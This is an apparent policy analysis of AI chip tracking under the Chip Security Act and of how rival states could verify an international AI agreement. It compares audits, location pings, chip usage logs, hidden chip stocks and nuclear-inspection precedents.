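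None of this shows that the method works against a dishonest owner. Alphabet wants to know where its chips are, whereas a smuggler would try to mislead the system. The association may therefore be right that the mandate is untested, even if NVIDIA can easily write the software. The phrase "potentially infeasible" is harder to defend as a description of the whole bill, because Commerce could rely on audits, and the June text calls for techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

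Trade associations have also asked for validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can test global deployment without deploying the system. Commerce could avoid the problem by starting with ping checks in a few countries, measuring the errors, and using audits elsewhere in the meantime.

### Which objections apply to which checks?

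Many objections to the bill are objections to pings or kill switches, and they apply much less to audits. The table compares the main risks.

| Concern | Site audits | Company attestations | Ping-based location |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ways to attack the chip | None in the chip, though inspectors need physical access | None in the chip | Flaws in the software that answers pings |
| Cost | Travel and skilled staff | Low for firms with good inventories | Software, landmark servers and follow-up |
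| Foreign trust | The host country may not want American inspectors | The buyer has to accept continuing American control | The buyer may suspect hidden functions |
| Lack of testing | Inspection is an established method, but replicas may fool inspectors | Easy to start, but depends on honest staff | Prototypes exist, but no published tests at scale |
| False alarms | Chips in repair, or mistakes in records | Mistakes in records | Slow connections, outages and chips switched off |

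**Company attestations** look like the easiest option to abuse. Super Micro is an American company, and the alleged fraud involved insiders. To guard against this, the June text requires American firms to keep continuous control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. A cloud company could meet that condition for servers it runs itself, but Super Micro couldn't meet it for servers it had sold. But the condition mentions only American firms and their subsidiaries, so Commerce would have to decide what to ask of the other firms it considers reliable.

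Dishonest insiders can defeat any of these checks if nobody reports them. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would encourage reports by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. On a fine of $300 million, the amount Seagate paid, a whistleblower would receive $30 million to $90 million, enough to tempt a warehouse worker who had seen someone moving serial-number stickers into reporting it. Whistleblowing requires no change to the chip, but it works only if someone knows about the fraud and is willing to report it.

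The security risk of location pings depends mostly on what else the software can do. A chip can answer a location check without accepting commands from outside, but any program that handles messages from the internet can contain a flaw. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund understates this risk when it argues that chips already send out data on temperature and power use. An owner may collect that data inside its own network, while a location check has to pass through the firewall to an outside server.

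A kill switch would be far more dangerous, because someone who stole its key might be able to shut down data centres around the world. The June text's limit therefore removes the most serious security objection, provided that Commerce doesn't bring kill switches back under another law.

### China's complaint, and NVIDIA's reply

Two months after the bill's introduction, China's internet regulator called NVIDIA to a meeting about "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

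NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that they had no kill switches either, and that adding them would help hackers. The regulator doesn't appear to have published evidence for its claim. NVIDIA later developed optional location software, but a program that the owner chooses to install is very different from a hidden function in the chip.

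The episode shows that a proposal to track chips can create suspicion before anyone has built the system. NVIDIA's denial becomes harder to believe if customers can't tell a location check from remote control. It would help to publish the source code of the program that answers pings, as NVIDIA has done for its monitoring software. Buyers could also watch what the program sends, but they would still have to trust the chip's firmware.

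### Would buyers go elsewhere?

The industry worries that foreign customers will buy untracked chips from someone else. A researcher could test this by comparing orders from buyers who face a tracking requirement with orders from similar buyers who don't, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

China is a poor test of whether customers would accept chip tracking. Its government wants to build up domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, so it has a reason to discourage purchases from NVIDIA whether or not the chips can be tracked. Smugglers can still charge Chinese buyers well above the manufacturer's price, which suggests that the security warnings haven't destroyed demand. But those buyers may believe that nobody can track smuggled chips, so their purchases don't show that customers would accept tracking.

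Buyers elsewhere have few alternatives for now. The bill would apply to AMD and Google as well as NVIDIA, so switching to another American designer wouldn't avoid it. The main alternative is Huawei, but its output is limited, and many of its chips go to customers in China. A large loss of sales therefore seems unlikely in the next year or two, but more plausible over five or ten years if Chinese production grows and governments come to see American chips as a risk.

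Better evidence on the market objection may arrive soon. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that NVIDIA will make GPU tracking mandatory for certain foreign clients. If those clients keep ordering at the same rate, the objection will look much weaker. A fall in orders would be harder to interpret, because some of the lost customers might have been smugglers.

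Huizenga's text would also have Commerce assess each year how competitive foreign chips are, and let it waive the requirements. To grant a waiver, Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other export powers hadn't dealt with the problem. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

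### False alarms, and who sees the data

The chance that a flagged chip was really diverted depends on how common smuggling is. Suppose the Commerce Department tracks a million chips with a check that flags 95% of diverted chips and mistakenly flags 1% of the others.

| Share of chips diverted | Diverted chips flagged | Honest chips flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
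| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

In the second case, more than nine out of ten alarms concern honest owners. This is only a nuisance if an alarm prompts a second check or a phone call. But if each alarm automatically shut down the chip, honestly owned chips worth about $300 million, at $30,000 each, would sit idle. An alarm should therefore start an inquiry rather than a punishment, and it is important that the June text allows time to check or repair the mechanism.

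The privacy risk depends on the tracking method and who runs it. A landmark server's operator would learn roughly where each chip is and when it is online. If a company had thousands of chips, the operator could also work out how fast it was expanding. NVIDIA would be an awkward operator for customers such as Google that design competing chips, and foreign companies might prefer not to send the data to the US government. Audits may show inspectors a building's layout and security arrangements. Company attestations reveal the least because the company can keep its inventory private, but this also leaves BIS with the least to check.

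An independent operator could limit the exposure by keeping the timing data and reporting only the chips that fail to BIS. The optional reporting duty in the June text would fit this arrangement because it concerns failures. The optional record of every chip's location and end user would undo much of the benefit by putting that information in one place. The text applies the existing confidentiality rules for export records, which limit public disclosure but wouldn't stop the spying that any chip registry might attract.

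The June text doesn't specify who would run the landmark servers. It requires Commerce to seek public comment on how companies should share information securely, and to propose ways of applying the rules in countries that have data-privacy laws or require data to stay within their borders. A landmark inside such a country could store the raw timings locally and send out only a pass or fail for each chip, though BIS would then need a way to check that the local operator was honest.

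## Could rival states use chip tracking to verify an AI agreement?

Under the Chip Security Act, American officials would check chips that American companies designed. In an agreement between rival states, each side would have to rely partly on chips designed by the other side's companies. Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would use more than 10²⁶ operations to train an AI model unless the other had seen its safety tests. China would have to rely partly on reports signed by NVIDIA's chips in American data centres, knowing that Washington could pressure NVIDIA. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips, because Beijing could pressure Huawei. Neither would accept the other's company as the only root of trust, and no obviously neutral country makes leading AI chips.

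A government suspected of breaking a treaty would also be much more powerful than the usual suspect in export enforcement, who is a buyer. It may be able to direct the designer, the foundry and the data centre's owner at once, whereas the designer and the foundry have reasons to help the inspectors when the suspect is a buyer.

### Chips that log their use

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for this situation. It has three parts:

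- **Chips log their use.** At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and hashes the part of the AI model in its memory. If the moments were predictable, an owner could swap in a harmless model just beforehand.
- **Owners explain the logs.** For each hash, the owner has to produce a record of the training run it came from. Inspectors check the record by repeating short pieces of the run on a computer cluster that both sides trust.
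- **Inspectors sample the chips.** A directory lists who owns each chip. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm that the owner still has them, read the logs and look for tampering. They can visit the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site.

Suppose a share r of the chips took part in a forbidden run. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have saved at least one within 30 days. The chance that s random inspections all miss the run is then

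(1 − 0.95r)ˢ.

Shavit applied this to a run of about 10²⁵ operations, hidden among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The run would occupy about 1,300 of them for a month. A 90% chance of catching it within 30 days would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 of these, the work would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

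The number of inspections needed grows with the world's computing power. Shavit's ten million chips are equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. If the total triples again in 2026, catching the same training run would take about 460,000 inspections a year. Catching a run of 10²⁶ operations would take only a tenth as many, because it would use more chips.

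The proposal also depends on assumptions about the supply chain. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips on a 14-nanometre process or better. Shavit suggests that an international consortium could film their key machines, follow the wafers to packaging, and make the last recorded holder responsible for anything that disappears. Other countries would notice a new factory by tracking sales of lithography machines, which print the circuits.

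Shavit relies on inspectors to find the damage that most physical attacks leave, rather than assuming that chips can withstand tampering by their owners. Collusion between the chipmaker and the owner is harder to deal with, because the chipmaker could sign firmware that contains a secret way to turn off the logs. This would be one of the main problems between rival states. Shavit mentions it in a footnote and recommends open roots of trust such as Caliptra.

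### What later reports add

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be well hidden or scattered. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Remote location checks would need better protection for the chips' keys, and most of the paper's other methods would take years to develop. States could therefore have an agreement sooner if they accepted more intrusive inspections, but this may be politically difficult.

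*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem differently. Inspectors have to confirm that declared uses of chips follow the rules. They also have to account for all the computing time at known data centres, and show that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Chip tracking helps mostly with hidden chips. The report proposes six layers of evidence:

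| Layer | What the other side has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip's designer and foundry | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps that read data passing between chips | The tap, which both sides would examine | Could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | The sensors, and a trusted cluster to check their data | Could be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain |
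| Whistleblower programmes | That some staff would report cheating | Nearly ready, with unclear effectiveness |
| Staff interviews | That staff can't all lie convincingly | Has precedents, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Its own spies and analysts | Has precedents, but third parties can't easily check the findings |

Each layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, but without much more research, a state could probably get around the first three. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend mostly on inspectors, whistleblowers and spies.

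*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining a global chip registry with limits on production. A limit would give inspectors at a factory a definite number to check. It would also require states to give up growth, which the paper doesn't assume they are willing to do.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export controls could serve as a trial for treaty verification. Such a trial would be useful practice with seals, samples and location checks. But an exporter can stop selling to a buyer who refuses an inspection, while a treaty inspector has much less leverage over a country that makes its own chips.

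### What a 1% error could hide

One per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000. According to Epoch AI, that was the size of the world's largest AI data centre in February 2025, and over two-fifths of the largest at the end of that year. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the hidden chips could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks.

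A count of the world's chips that is 99% accurate could miss a serious violation if a single government controlled the whole missing 1%. Clerical mistakes spread over hundreds of owners wouldn't matter much, because nobody could use all those chips together.

Public estimates are far less accurate than this. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% intervals span a factor of about two. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the NVIDIA estimates come from dividing the company's revenue by approximate prices. This method gave an estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, while NVIDIA's own figure was 3 million. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the difference is 1.15 million H100-equivalents, nearly six times the 1% error. Treaty inspectors would therefore need the makers' serial numbers.

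Even with serial numbers, some chips would be hard to account for. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, except for the last row, which comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The groups overlap, so adding the numbers together would count some chips more than once.

| Group | H100-equivalents | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sold but not yet running at the end of 2025 | About 4 million | Chips in boxes can't answer a location check |
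| H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024 | 3.6 million | Nobody was tracking them |
| A100s sold in 2022 | 220,000 | Owners may soon report them as scrapped |
| Chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | The owners are hiding them |
| All chips available to China, including those it rents abroad | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | Estimates vary widely |

**Chips sold before tracking began** become a bigger problem the longer governments wait. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of them, and that governments might be unable to find some. An agreement would probably have to start with each side declaring the chips it has. Inspectors could compare the declarations with old sales records, but checking a sample of the declared chips wouldn't reveal undeclared ones. A state with more untracked chips could also hide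 a larger training run from the system.

This problem shrinks as the world's stock of chips grows. If the stock keeps tripling every year, all the chips sold by the end of 2025 will make up only a ninth of it two years later.

Scrapped chips need almost as much attention as new ones. Epoch AI puts the lifespan of an NVIDIA chip at three to six years, so many of the A100s from 2022 are near the end of their lives. If a government could declare them all scrapped without proof, they would be enough to fill the 1% gap. Inspectors from the other side would therefore need to witness the destruction described earlier.

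Chinese production is harder to estimate than American production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken NVIDIA as the leading source of China's AI computing power, at least on paper. But Epoch AI takes its Huawei volumes from outside analysts, and in its data it describes the ranges as "relatively unprincipled". NVIDIA already publishes its revenue every quarter, but counting chips under a treaty would require China to reveal much more than it does now.

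China's smaller stock of chips makes large-scale cheating there easier to notice. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If those shares hold for the stock at the end of 2025, the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million. Hiding 200,000 would mean concealing 10% of China's stock but only 1.4% of America's. China therefore has good reason to demand a more precise count of American chips than the United States needs of Chinese ones.

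### Could a state build a secret factory?

A state could also make chips in a factory that inspectors don't know about, instead of hiding some of a declared factory's output. Epoch AI counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77 H100-equivalents, so 200,000 H100-equivalents would take about 260,000 of these chips. Using the earlier figures of two logic dies per chip, about 80 candidate dies per wafer and a yield of 60% to 80%, the factory would need between 8,100 and 10,800 wafers, which would take 8 to 11 months at 1,000 wafers a month.

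The factory could therefore be fairly small, but it would still need lithography machines, engineers, packaging and a supply of high-bandwidth memory. Foreign suppliers remain important. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that American and allied equipment controls have kept SMIC, Huawei's main foundry, at 7-nanometre technology. It also calculates that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, they would have only about 4% of the total computing power of NVIDIA's output.

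Tracking chipmaking equipment works best for machines that a country has not yet imported. Inspectors would also have to find and tag the machines already in China, and the method would become much weaker if Chinese companies learned to make advanced machines themselves. The United States could also build a secret chip factory, and its companies have easier access to the equipment.

### How similar is nuclear inspection?

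The usual model for such an agreement is the 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which the IAEA helps to enforce. IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers, and use cameras to watch stored material between visits. Shavit notes that 33 countries have nuclear power but only nine have nuclear weapons. This difference is encouraging, though it's hard to separate the effect of inspections from that of alliances and other pressures.

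Iraq showed the limits of checking declared material. It had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of which had been in other buildings at the same site. The inventory of declared material had given little warning of it. States later agreed to let inspectors visit more places and collect dust samples to look for traces of undeclared work. Even a perfect directory of declared chips would have the same weakness as Iraq's inventory, because it would not include chips that a state had kept secret.

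One advantage of counting chips rather than nuclear material is that chips come in whole units with their own numbers, so an honest count could be almost exact. Plants handle plutonium in bulk, and their measurements always contain some error. If a plant processes 8 tonnes a year and its measurements are off by 1%, it can't account for 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

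There are many more chips than nuclear weapons. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, while there are millions of AI chips, owned by many private companies. Chips also don't emit radiation or leave telltale dust, so an inspector can't detect a hidden stock by swabbing a wall.

A hidden stock of chips matters less as the world total grows, which helps inspectors. Plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, but a hidden stock of 200,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 1% of the world total to about 0.1% in two years if the total kept tripling every year. The stock wouldn't become harmless that quickly, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same chips.

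Misuse of chips is harder to detect than misuse of uranium centrifuges. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but making bomb material means running them for longer and in a different arrangement. A data centre can switch from a weather forecast to a forbidden training run within minutes, without moving any equipment.

The non-proliferation treaty is also politically different, since it lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and focuses its inspections on the others. An AI agreement would have to include inspections of the leading powers. The START treaties are a closer precedent, because Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

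### Evidence that both sides could accept

Rival states could agree on a small monitoring device, such as a tap on the cables between chips, and publish its design so that both could examine it. Neither would then have to trust a complete AI accelerator made by the other.

They would still need to know that the finished devices matched the design. One side could make 1,000 of them and let the other choose 500 at random to take apart. If the maker had tampered with ten, the chance that all ten would escape selection would be about one in 1,000. A single altered device would have an even chance of escaping, but it would hide only the traffic of the chips attached to it. If each device cost $100, the test would destroy $50,000 worth of equipment, compared with $15 million for 500 accelerators at $30,000 each. As with chip imaging, the test fails if inspectors can't detect the alteration. It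 also can't reveal a flaw in the agreed design that only one side has noticed.

Records could require several signatures. For example, American, Chinese and third-country inspectors might all have to sign before an owner could remove a chip from the directory as scrapped. One government then couldn't write off working chips alone, but any of the three could block an honest entry to make a rival look bad. Accepting two signatures out of three would prevent this, but the third country could then help a cheating government write off working chips. A reasonable compromise might be to require both rivals' signatures for routine entries and send disputes to the third country.

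States could also detect large data centres by their power use, without tracking chips. Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power use by multiplying the chips' maximum power by 2.5, to allow for cooling and other equipment. On that estimate, 200,000 H100s would need about 350 megawatts, and the same computing power in newer B200s would need about 240. A single site of that size would be hard to hide from satellites or from anyone with electricity grid data. If the chips were split across twenty sites, each would need only 12 to 18 megawatts and would be much easier to pass off as ordinary industry.

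Secrecy also becomes harder to keep as more people know. If 500 people know about a hidden cluster, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92%. With 50 people, it's 22%. These numbers are illustrative, since a government can choose loyal staff and punish those who talk. Still, a secret factory and a secret data centre together would probably be much riskier than either alone.

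Intelligence agencies can find things that inspectors have no right to see, but a government may be unwilling to reveal how it learned them. It could still use the findings to decide which site to inspect next, though only if the treaty allowed short-notice inspections of undeclared sites.

### What a count would not reveal about use

Even a perfect count of chips would show only what each side could do. A country with a million declared H100s could keep every one in its registered building and still use them for a forbidden training run. Tallying chips by location would also count those in a Malaysian data centre as Malaysia's, even if a Chinese company rented the whole building.

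To check how chips are used, inspectors have to account for the hours they were available. A site with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can explain 97% of them, about 2.2 million are left unexplained. At 40% of full speed, the chips could perform 3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, well below the treaty's limit. But three such sites could together exceed 10²⁶ in a year if they saved their intermediate results and continued the same run each month.

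Shavit's logs are meant to close this gap, but they depend on an unsolved problem, which is how to detect a false training record that an owner has invented to match the hash on the chip. In 2023, the known methods for checking such records had no proof of security, and researchers had found ways to defeat some of them. Firmware also couldn't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit therefore expected that owners would have to exempt some chips from logging, so the guarantee would cover only the rest.

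*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the simpler option of limiting the connections between chips. Groups of 128 chips could have fast links within the group but very slow links to the outside. They could still run a finished model and send its answers to users, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check these limits by examining the cables and equipment, without seeing the owner's code.

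None of these checks would control a trained model. Its owner can copy the files without leaving a trace, and Shavit points out that the copies can run on gaming chips that the directory doesn't cover.
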